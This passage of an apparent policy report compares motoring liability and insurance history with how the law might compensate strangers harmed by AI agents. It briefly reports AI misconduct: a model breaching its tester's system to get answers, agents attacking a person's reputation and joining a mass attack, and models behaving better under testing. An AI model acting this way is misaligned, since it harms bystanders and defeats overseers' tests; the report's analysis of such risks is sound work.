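The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, passed a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry's record, empowered the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles and made it illegal to sell one that did not comply. Manufacturers also had to notify owners of safety defects, but they did not have to repair the defects free of charge until 1974. Under the 1966 Act, meeting a federal standard did not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits.

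Federal regulators could choose a design before anyone was hurt, apply it to every manufacturer and weigh its cost. The *Hatch* court thought a jury should not do these things. Yet most of the first standards protected people inside the car, with seat belts, safer windscreens and steering columns that collapsed in a crash. One protected people outside by banning hubcaps and wheel nuts with projecting wings.

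Legislation can leave bystanders as unprotected as court rulings can. US regulators did not propose a test of how hard a bonnet strikes a pedestrian's head until 2024, although the European Union had required new types of car to meet pedestrian tests since 2005. Buyers could compare cars and complain about them, and voters mostly thought of themselves as drivers, so pedestrians had less influence.

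### A maker that keeps hold of its product

By the time a Buick left the dealer, its manufacturer no longer controlled it, so the duty Cardozo described concerned what happened in the factory. A developer that hosts its model still controls it while customers use it, and can also see what they ask the agent to do.

Courts had to work out for themselves what carmakers should do when they learned of a defect after the sale. General Motors discovered a fault in the power brakes of its 1953 Buicks and told dealers to fix the cars as they came in, without warning the owners. One owner brought a car in after its brakes had failed. A mechanic forgot about the brakes, drove the car forward and crushed the leg of a colleague, Clifford Comstock, against another vehicle. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company should have warned the owners as soon as it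 knew.

The case for a continuing duty is stronger for an AI developer than for a carmaker. General Motors could only send letters, while a developer can correct the fault directly. If a developer ignores a report of misbehaviour for a month, a court should give little weight to how safe the model seemed at release.

A continuing duty has drawbacks for customers. A developer can watch for harm only by examining what customers' agents do, and that work may involve legal papers or medical questions. A sudden correction may also break a system that a hospital relies on. Developers would have to weigh these drawbacks against the harm they could prevent, much as a carmaker has to decide whether a fault justifies telling people to stop driving. None of this applies to developers that publish their models' weights and keep no control over the copies. They are in Buick's position, and a court would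 have to focus on what they knew when they released the model.

MacPherson v. Buick suggests that a firm that builds a booking agent on another company's model would count as the agent's manufacturer. Buick was responsible for the car even though it had bought the defective wheel from another company. Similarly, the firm would have to test the model in the job it had built the agent to do. If it paid damages, it could seek repayment from the model's developer.

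### The European directive of December 2026

The European Union has written much of this into its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial later modification may bring them under the new one. Each member state must turn the new directive into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers reach over the internet. A manufacturer that was not careless must still pay for harm caused by a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. When deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release and any security requirements that apply to it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's responsibility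 for the result. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. But a software manufacturer that still controls its product remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This is close to the duty in *Comstock*, with software updates as the remedy. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, so an injured bystander need not sue abroad.

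The rules on evidence also help claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose documents once the claim looks plausible, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if that is likely.

The clinic, however, could not use them. The directive lets any injured individual claim, including a bystander, but only for certain kinds of loss.

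| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Private files that an agent destroys or corrupts | Yes, but there may be nothing to pay if a free backup exists |
| Business records that an agent destroys or corrupts | No |
| Data that an agent copies and leaves intact | No |
| Lost income with no injury or damage behind it | No |
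| Any loss suffered by a company or public agency | No |

Hugging Face and Services Australia could not claim under the directive even if they were European, because neither is an individual. The clinic would be excluded for the same reason, and also because its appointments are business records. A patient whose medical history an agent had copied would also get nothing under the directive, though European privacy law might help. Scott Shambaugh could claim over the attack on his character only if it had caused him a medically recognised illness. Someone whose family photographs an agent had wiped would have a stronger claim than any of them.

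Manufacturers also need not pay if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The defence fits AI worryingly well, because a developer could say that nobody knows how to find every dangerous tendency in a model. A court might answer that people are entitled to expect models that stay out of strangers' computers, even if they are not entitled to expect perfect ones. If the harm came from a prototype running inside the company, as in July 2026, the court would first have to decide whether the prototype had been put into service.

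### Sharing the bill between operator and developer

Nobody had to divide the blame for OpenAI's own incidents, but one at Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a model's developer and operator can be different parties. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that the institute was testing a model's ability to attack computers when the model tried to breach the institute's own test system to find the answers to an impossible exercise. If the model had reached a stranger's system instead, the institute would have been the operator, because it set the impossible task, and the company that trained the model would have been the developer.

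Arbel and colleagues think the law should connect each action to the humans most able to control it, which is a sensible starting point. The operator chooses the task, the permissions and the number of copies, while the developer chooses the training and the safeguards. If an agent causes harm through a permission it did not need, the operator could have prevented the harm by withholding that permission, and the developer might never have known the agent had it.

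Other precautions cost far less when the developer takes them. Suppose 10,000 companies run the same agent, and each company's copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing $40,000 of damage to a stranger. The expected damage is $40 a year for each company and $400,000 for all of them. The developer could halve that by spending $100,000 on further training. To get the same reduction, each company would have to pay an employee $720 a year to check the agent's work, for a total of $7.2 million.

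If victims can sue only the companies, none of them will spend $720 to save $20. The developer will not spend the $100,000 either, unless enough customers threaten to leave, because it pays for none of the damage. If the companies can recover from the developer what they pay to victims, the developer saves $200,000 by spending $100,000. The result is the same whomever the victim sues first, as long as the companies can pass the cost on to the developer.

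Developers can try to avoid liability through terms of service that make the operator promise to cover any claim, and a small travel agency is in no position to negotiate. Such a term binds only the people who agreed to it, so it cannot take away a bystander's own claim against the developer, which is a good reason to give bystanders one. Developers may answer, as the leasing companies did, that they cannot supervise every customer. That argument was stronger for the leasing companies, because they could not see where their cars went.

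How a court divides liability matters most to the bystander when one of the two cannot pay. Suppose a court finds the developer 70% responsible for the clinic's $40,000 loss and the marketing company 30%, but the developer is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the clinic gets $12,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect all $40,000 from the marketing company, which must then try to recover $28,000 from the developer. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

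The marketing company will think this unfair because it was responsible for less than a third of the harm, but it chose the developer, and the clinic chose neither of them. If the marketing company is bankrupt too, the clinic will have a judgment that nobody can pay.

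## Compulsory insurance and funds for victims

Liability rules determine who owes a victim money, but they don't ensure that person can pay. Motorists could buy liability insurance from about 1900, but it was originally meant to protect the assets of wealthy drivers (Robinette, 2013, *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory*). In the 1920s, legislators began to require it to protect the people drivers hit.

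### Who got paid

In 1928 a committee of lawyers and judges at Columbia University began a large study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, of compensation for automobile accidents. Its investigators looked into about 8,800 accidents. Dougherty's *Review of the Report of the Committee to Study Compensation* lists seven places: Boston, New Haven, New York, Philadelphia, San Francisco, and Muncie and Terre Haute in Indiana. The study's director, the Philadelphia lawyer Shippen Lewis, counts ten in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*. He says the investigators took ordinary cases from public records and followed them up in person.

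The committee reported in 1932. The table shows how often victims or their families received anything, and how often they received enough to cover their losses.

| Injury | Paid something: insured motorist | Paid something: uninsured | Losses covered: insured motorist | Losses covered: uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
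| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

The committee counted only medical and funeral bills as losses from a death, so a family that had lost its breadwinner could appear fully compensated. Insurers paid an average of $1,400 in 165 fatal cases. In 129 others, uninsured motorists paid an average of $80 towards bills that averaged $600.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap a little. Uninsured motorists paid more often in Connecticut, where the investigators cross-checked their information more carefully, so the investigators may have missed some payments elsewhere. Motorists with property were also more likely to buy insurance, so the table partly compares people who had money with people who did not. But the results were much the same in Massachusetts, where poor motorists had to insure too. Insurers there paid nothing in only 8% of 1,749 cases from Boston and Worcester. Nationally, about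 27% of motor vehicles had liability insurance in 1929.

Connecticut and several other states had tried a milder remedy, the financial responsibility law. It usually let a motorist drive uninsured until he had an accident, and then required him to prove that he could pay for the next one. That requirement did nothing for the first victim, and the committee estimated that such laws affected fewer than 1% of drivers.

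### The Columbia plan

The committee wanted compulsory insurance that paid victims regardless of fault. The owner's insurer would cover medical costs and a share of lost wages for anyone the car injured, on a fixed scale like the one for injuries at work. A board would decide claims without a jury, and victims would give up the right to sue for more. The plan went further than Lord Danesfort's bills in Britain because it would have paid even victims who were solely to blame.

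The committee expected this insurance to cost motorists slightly less than Massachusetts's compulsory liability insurance if benefits followed that state's scale for injured workers. On New York's more generous scale, it would cost 48% to 61% more. Lewis suggested covering only pedestrians at first and adding other victims once a state had a few years' experience of the costs.

The insurers fought the plan. In *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, P. Tecumseh Sherman, a lawyer for their trade association, imagines a robber who dashes into traffic to escape, runs into a carefully driven car and collects a pension from its owner's insurer, perhaps while in prison. A drunken driver who rammed a sober one could claim too. Lawmakers could have excluded such people and kept the plan, as Danesfort's bills did, though every exclusion would have brought back some of the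 argument about fault.

Sherman's practical objections were harder to answer. An injured worker has wages to go back to, but a housewife or a retired man could go on claiming for a disability that nobody could check. Lewis accepted that this was a serious problem. Sherman also thought nobody could predict the cost, and noted that medical payments to injured workers in Massachusetts had risen by about 450% between 1915 and 1930. The plan would still leave out people hit by stolen cars, by drivers who fled, and by uninsured cars from other states.

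Insurance companies opposed compulsory liability insurance just as strongly, even though it would have forced millions of people to buy their product. Lewis thought they feared that if the state required everyone to buy insurance, it would soon offer the insurance itself.

No state adopted the Columbia plan. In the early 1970s some states passed "no-fault" laws that let people be compensated for smaller injuries without proof of blame. The movement then stalled, and about a dozen jurisdictions still had such a law when Robinette wrote.

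### Massachusetts from 1927

Massachusetts made insurance compulsory for car owners from January 1927, and no other state did the same for about thirty years. An owner could not register a car without a certificate from an insurer or, in rare cases, a bond or a deposit of $5,000. According to Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, the policy had to cover deaths and injuries that the car caused on the state's public roads, up to $5,000 for one victim and $10,000 for one accident, so three pedestrians with claims of $5,000 each would have had to share $10,000. It did not have to cover damaged property or, from 1936, guests in the car. The victim still had to prove fault.

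Even if a motorist had lied to get his policy or broken its terms, the law required his insurer to pay a victim who won in court. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the motorist.

The state commissioner of insurance set the premiums. For the cheapest class of private car, a Boston owner paid $31 in 1927 and $67.65 in 1936, while owners in most country districts paid $18 and $27.50. The commissioner had cut rates sharply in 1927, and statewide rates rose by only about a quarter in the ten years from 1926, the last year of voluntary insurance. Opponents nevertheless blamed the law for the rise after 1927.

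The commissioner had to guess the 1927 rates from the record of cars whose owners had chosen to insure, because nobody had any record of claims under a compulsory law. According to Constable's *Massachusetts Compulsory Automobile Liability Insurance*, the rates allowed for claims to take up 59.8% of premiums, but claims took up 68.7%, so the rates were about 15% too low. In August 1928, with elections approaching, the commissioner proposed to raise them in and around Boston. After two weeks of attacks from politicians and newspapers, he resigned without setting any rates, protesting against "the introduction of a factor of political expediency" into a mathematical problem. From 1927 to 1935, claims exceeded the allowance for them by 13%.

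Compulsory insurance produced good data because every car had a policy and every insurer reported its claims to one bureau. After one year, the bureau could see that private cars from Chelsea cost insurers about $59 each in annual claims, while those from Belmont, a few miles away, cost $17.

Insurers could also refuse bad drivers, but a motorist whose insurer cancelled his policy could complain to a state board, and over 18,000 did so between 1930 and 1935. The board upheld the insurer in 37% of these cases. In more than half, the motorist kept his policy, often because the insurer gave in before the board ruled. Lewis would have let insurers turn down anyone and made rejected motorists deposit money before they could drive.

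### Did insurance make drivers reckless?

Opponents argued that drivers would have less reason to avoid accidents if insurers paid for them. An official commission in Massachusetts had raised this worry as early as 1922. The death figures give it little support. Between 1926 and 1935, deaths per gallon of fuel sold fell by 32% in Massachusetts, 25% in the other five New England states combined, and 28% in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Fuel sales are only a rough measure of driving, and the states differed in other ways, but a large increase in recklessness should have appeared in these figures.

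Between 1927 and 1933 the number of claims per insured car rose by 39% in Massachusetts and by 9% in ten other states, and by 1934 the Massachusetts rate was about double the rate elsewhere. Motoring lawsuits in the state nearly doubled after the law took effect. But the average cost of a claim fell by 14%, so between 1927 and 1934 the cost of claims per car rose about as fast as in the rest of the country. Claims rose but deaths did not, which suggests that people were claiming for injuries they would once have put up with, or had not suffered. Blanchard could not tell how much of the increase was fraud, but some motorists apparently invented injuries to get their dented cars paid for.

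Modern evidence for the charge is better. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made insurance compulsory, and concluded that reducing the number of uninsured drivers led to more deaths. This conclusion depends on separating the effect of the insurance laws from everything else that changed in those states, which is difficult. They also found that no-fault laws raised deaths, whereas David Loughran of the RAND Corporation had found no such effect in 2001.

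It is also unclear why compulsory insurance should change the behaviour of the drivers it newly covers. Drivers with nothing to lose in a lawsuit did not drive carefully for fear of one, and most drivers with property were already insured. Lewis thought people drove carefully because they feared a crash and the criminal law. An AI agent has no body to injure, and its operator sits at a desk, so insurance could weaken an operator's caution more than it weakened a driver's. The best protection is probably to make the operator bear part of each loss, as an ordinary insurance excess does. The insurer would pay the victim in full and then collect that part from the operator.

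### Britain and the uninsured driver

Britain made third-party insurance compulsory in the Road Traffic Act 1930. Anyone who used a car on the road without it, or let somebody else do so, risked a fine of £50 or three months in prison and normally lost the right to hold a licence for a year. The law covered deaths and injuries but not property. Unlike Massachusetts, Britain let insurers set premiums, and they had promised not to raise them immediately. Six years later, according to Deak, motorists were not complaining much about the cost.

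British victims fared worse than those in Massachusetts if the motorist had hidden something important when he bought the policy, because the insurer could then cancel it and pay nobody. The victim had to sue the motorist, make him bankrupt and then pursue the insurer, and only at that stage learned whether the policy was valid. In 1934 Parliament required the insurer to pay the victim's judgment unless it went to court within three months of the victim's lawsuit and proved that the motorist had deceived it. Parliament also barred insurers from refusing to pay victims because of the driver's age, the state of the car or the number of people in it.

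The Act did not say what should happen when there was no policy at all. In *Monk v. Warbey* (1935), a car's owner had lent it to a friend, and a third man was driving when it injured Monk. The owner's insurance did not cover other drivers, and neither the friend nor the driver had insurance or money. The Court of Appeal made the owner pay because he had broken the Act by letting uninsured people use his car. Twelve years earlier, the same court had refused to let the owner of a damaged vehicle rely on a breach of the lorry regulations. This time it reasoned that Parliament had passed the insurance rule to protect people in Monk's position, and that fining the owner would not help them.

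That helped only if the owner had money. In 1946 the insurers, under an agreement with the government, set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau to pay victims when nobody else could. If an uninsured driver did not pay court-ordered compensation for an injury within seven days, the bureau paid it. All motor insurers contributed in proportion to their premiums, so insured motorists paid for the uninsured. Victims of hit-and-run drivers could not get a court order because they had nobody to sue. The bureau at first paid some of them voluntarily, and accepted a duty to pay only in 1969.

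Funds for victims are still necessary even where insurance has been compulsory for decades. About one in seven American drivers is uninsured, although every state except New Hampshire requires coverage.

### Claims by formula

Once most drivers were insured, fault mattered less in practice than in law. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross followed insurance adjusters in the 1960s and found that their supervisors mainly wanted them to close cases quickly. According to Robinette, adjusters looked at who had broken a traffic rule and hardly ever asked what a reasonable driver would have done. They sorted cases into types such as rear-end collisions and red lights, and paid something on most claims with a provable loss.

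Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom (2015) describes "settlement mills", claimants' law firms that take on many clients with little screening and process their claims in a "mechanized, routinized and systematized" way. The online law journal Jotwell's review of her later work adds that lawyers and adjusters use settlement formulas, so most car claims end quickly and cheaply. In the few that go to trial, winners receive $16,000 on average.

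A bystander with a minor injury does better this way than the law of negligence promised, because he gets a modest sum without having to prove much. The seriously injured do less well. The Columbia investigators had already found that insurers tended to pay more than the loss on small claims and less than the loss on large ones. Formulas also attract false claims. Engstrom cites an estimate that about 42% of reported neck and back sprains in some states were either invented or older than the accident.

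Insurers could use formulas because they had seen thousands of nearly identical collisions. They may come to use formulas for common harms caused by AI agents, such as the cost of restoring a deleted database, but so far there are too few claims to form a pattern.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

Most companies that run AI agents rely on insurance written before agents existed. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents sits in conventional policies that neither mention the risk nor exclude it. The insurance industry calls this silent cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

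Whether insurance would pay for the loss to the clinic whose appointments an agent deleted would depend on which policy the marketing company had bought. The standard American general liability policy has excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property since the early 2000s, so it would probably not pay, but a cyber or professional liability policy might.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Depending on the form, they remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when generative AI caused the harm. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create content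 or responses, including code. The agents in this report's examples would therefore fall under it. If a business with this exclusion in its policy had been running the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, it would have had to pay any damages itself. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other kinds of business policy.

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). These figures do not show how many policies now contain an exclusion. A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back for fear of losing customers. So far, cyber insurers have mostly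 clarified their policy wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes the kind of case that worries them, in which a company gives an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes private data. No hacker is involved, and the agent may have had permission to be on the network.

Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI, covering risks such as a model that performs worse than promised, gives false answers or infringes copyright. These risks mainly concern the company that uses the model and its customers, so the insurance may not cover damage an agent does to a stranger's server. The specialist policies also have low limits of $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance in all.

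### A thousand cars and a thousand copies

Insurance works for cars because their accidents are mostly unrelated. If an insurer covers 1,000 cars, and each has a 1% chance in a year of causing a $1,000 claim, it should expect ten claims a year, or $10,000. That total typically varies by only about $3,100 (one standard deviation), and more than twenty claims would come up less than once in 500 years. If the insurer charges each owner $15 a year and keeps some money in reserve, it can promise to pay every victim.

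Now suppose the insurer covers 1,000 copies of one AI agent. They share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year, and if it appears, every copy causes a $1,000 claim. Claims still average $10,000 a year, but each year the insurer will owe either nothing or $1 million. If it set aside $20,000 a year from premiums, it would need 50 years to save $1 million, and there is a 40% chance that the flaw would appear before then. In that case, victims would share whatever the insurer had.

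Insuring 100,000 cars reduces the likely variation to about 3% of the expected claims. Copies of the same agent do not spread the risk in this way because they share the same flaws, and the possible bill for 100,000 copies grows to $100 million. An insurer could spread its risk by covering different models, provided that their flaws were unrelated.

| What the insurer covers | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Bill if one flaw appears |
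|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated cars | $10,000 | $3,100 | none shared |
| 1,000 agents on ten models | $10,000 | $31,500 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 agents on three models | $10,000 | $57,400 | $333,000 |
| 1,000 agents on one model | $10,000 | $99,500 | $1,000,000 |

The market is closer to the third row than to the second. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Models from different companies may also share flaws, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

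The example is harsher than reality in some ways. A flaw may appear only in particular tasks, so that 50 copies fail and 950 do not. If the failures are spread over weeks, a developer that hosts the model can correct the remaining copies after the first few claims. But at Hugging Face, 700 agents joined one attack within days, leaving little time for corrections.

Policy limits could also leave victims without full compensation. Massachusetts capped payments at $10,000 per accident, and it was usually obvious what counted as one accident. If a shared flaw damages 1,000 clinics, an insurer may argue that this was one event under a single limit of $1 million. Clinics that had each lost $40,000 would then get $1,000 apiece. Trout and colleagues want policies to state which losses count as one event. They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the model provider.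 That is prudent for the insurers, but it would remove cover in the case where the most strangers would need it.

### Setting a price without loss data

The Massachusetts commissioner's guess in 1926 was wrong by about 15%, but insurers survived because car claims arrived steadily and each year's figures improved the next year's rates. An insurer that misjudged the risk of a flaw shared by many AI agents might not find out for years, and the claims could then bankrupt it all at once. Data on agents also goes out of date faster. The length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so Trout and colleagues expect conventional statistics to lag behind the systems they describe.

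One proposal is to price insurance for agents largely on tests, using scores in place of claims records, much as a cyber insurer may hire people to try to break into a customer's network. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents, so the proposal also describes its business. An insurer has one advantage over an official examiner, because it loses money if its tests are too easy. But it has the same difficulty with models that recognise tests, since a premium based on good behaviour during testing will be too low if the agent behaves worse afterwards.

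Other proposals rely on expert judgement. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), by the same lead author, Cristian Trout, suggests asking experts, including the developers themselves, how likely a catastrophe is and charging each developer accordingly. Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, so Trout adds a scoring method. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This can reward honesty when people answer independently, but it would work less well if a few companies agreed on their answers beforehand. It also cannot produce knowledge that none of the experts has.

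Requiring a bond avoids the question of price, since the operator deposits a fixed sum. Werbach's top tier of registration for agents includes a bond, and British motorists could deposit £15,000 instead of insuring. But a deposit large enough to cover a serious break-in would exclude the travel agency and be a small sum for OpenAI.

### Pools and state backstops

Shipowners had a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when ordinary insurers would not cover all the damage their ships might do. From 1855 they formed mutual clubs, whose members shared one another's claims. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* takes these clubs as a model for insuring AI agents, and Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for the developers of the most advanced models. Members would know the technology far better than an outside insurer and would have a reason to watch each other, because they would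 all pay for one member's carelessness. But shipping had hundreds of owners and AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a loss that would ruin one might be too large for all of them to cover together.

The American nuclear industry combines private insurance with a pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which dates from 1957, each operator buys as much private insurance as the market will offer. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any losses above that. CSIS recommends preparing a similar layered scheme for AI losses that hit many companies at once.

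*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying more of the nuclear rules. Developers would have to carry insurance, and they alone would be liable for critical incidents, regardless of fault but only up to a limit. Victims would know whom to claim from and would not have to investigate what went wrong. But the scheme covers only events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, so it leaves out the clinic. Any compensation beyond the developer's limit would be up to the government.

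A state guarantee moves part of the loss to taxpayers, including the bystanders. If the guarantee is free, a developer keeps the profits from a risky model while the public bears the worst outcomes. To prevent this, Trout's other paper proposes that developers pay the government for the guarantee in advance, at a price that rises with the risk, and that some of the money go to safety research.

None of these schemes would help someone harmed by an agent that nobody can trace. The Motor Insurers' Bureau is a better model for those cases. A similar fund could compensate victims of uninsured and untraced agents with money from insurers, charged in proportion to the AI business they write. It would raise too little if insurers kept excluding AI, so a charge on companies that sell access to models and computing might be safer. People who run open-weight models on their own machines would escape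 that charge, as uninsured motorists escape the bureau's levy.

Compulsory insurance needs somebody who can refuse permission to the uninsured. Massachusetts would not register an uninsured car, and Britain would not license one. An AI agent can reach a website without being registered, so a legislature that wanted every operator to be insured would have to make cloud companies, banks or the websites ask for proof of insurance. An agent ID could include that proof.

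A fund would also need a way to check claims. A person who said an unknown car had hit him usually had an injury to show a doctor. But a company could delete its own files and blame an unknown agent, and the fund would have little to examine unless the company had kept good logs.

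## Self-driving cars: motoring law applied to software

Legislators have already had to apply motoring law to self-driving cars. Such a car has number plates, an owner and an insurer, but there may be nobody at the wheel to hold a licence, pay a fine or stop after an accident. The negligence rule also depends on there being a driver whose care a court can judge. Britain, Germany and the American states have each had to decide who takes on the driver's legal responsibilities.

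### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain dealt with compensation first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, in force since April 2021, the insurer is liable if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The part of the Act headed *Automated vehicles* covers damage to "an insured person or any other person", which includes bystanders. The insurer can then claim against whoever else was liable, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills explains. That will often be the manufacturer.

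Suppose a car driving itself turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her leg. She has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. If she was partly to blame, she gets less. The insurer pays her and must then prove a defect to get its money back. It can prove one more easily than she could, because it employs engineers and may have seen the same fault in other claims. If it fails, motorists bear the cost through their premiums.

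British law now treats her better than if a careful human driver had hit her, because she would then still get nothing.

The Act leaves open what "caused" means. If a child runs out and the car brakes as hard as any car could, a court might hold that the car caused the accident by hitting the child, or that the child caused it by running out. No court seems to have decided this. The Act also applies only to cars on an official list, which was empty when the government first published it in 2022.

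### Britain: a company answers for the driving

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with permission to drive and with criminal liability. It creates a "self-driving test" for the vehicle in place of a driving test for a person. The transport secretary may authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the car drives.

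The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. That person must still be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals. If nobody in the car has that role, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The transport secretary can also issue a redress notice to a company that has broken its regulatory duties. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, notes that a notice can cover road users' loss, damage, or even "inconvenience" and "annoyance". Lord Sankey's pedestrian with mud in his eye could therefore complain without going to court, although a minister would decide whether to act.

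Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), which covers the position at the end of July, permits for self-driving taxi and bus services became available on 15 May 2026, and the government expected the first pilot services to carry passengers before the end of the year. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. The authorisation system still needs further regulations. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reports that the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027.

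The government also consulted until September on draft safety principles, which would require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

### Germany: the keeper and the technical supervisor

Germany had much less to change. Its 1909 law made a car's keeper liable without requiring victims to prove that anyone had driven badly, so the rule applies equally to a car with no driver. When the German parliament allowed driverless cars in approved areas in 2021, it kept that rule and doubled the cap on payments for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident when the car was driving itself.

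The 2021 law added a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the software cannot decide alone. The supervisor need not watch every car constantly. If the car cannot handle a situation, it must stop in a safe place and contact the supervisor. The keeper must arrange this supervision, insure against the supervisor's mistakes and store data on the car's journeys for the authorities.

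A person harmed by a driverless car in Germany can claim from the keeper without having to find out whether the software, the supervisor or the maintenance was at fault.

### The American states

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states license drivers. This division works poorly when the vehicle is also the driver. State rules differ. Texas, for example, has treated the owner of a self-driving system as its operator for traffic offences since 2017, but did not require companies to get state authorisation until 2026. Injured people mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

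California issues permits for self-driving vehicles in stages. Under the rules described in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' (DMV) *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a car manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply for commercial use. It must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase and submit a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, how fast they go, and where and in what weather they operate.

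Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little about crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers had about four police-reported crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operated from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, an average driver would have about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A test of that length might reveal a very unsafe system, but it could not distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Like the early driving test, it is more useful as a condition of entry than as a measure of safety, so the DMV has to judge safety by what happens afterwards.

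Until 1 July 2026, California's police had no way of ticketing an empty car. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they remarked that their citation books had no box for "robot". Officers can now issue a notice to the manufacturer. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer tells the car's remote operator that a notice is coming and leaves it where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous, and may lose its permit if it fails to do so.

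The notice carries no fine. A DMV official quoted by the Miami Herald said it goes to the manufacturer because the manufacturer can correct the car's behaviour. A £10 penalty might have made a motorist in 1903 drive more slowly, but it would be too small to influence a company the size of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A pattern of notices that puts Waymo's permit at risk might lead it to change how its cars drive.

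On 11 November 2026, the DMV used its power to impose partial restrictions and barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California. The state had acted before anyone was hurt, and its single order applied to every car Waymo ran in California.

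### The woman under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The human driver fled, and the police appear never to have found that person.

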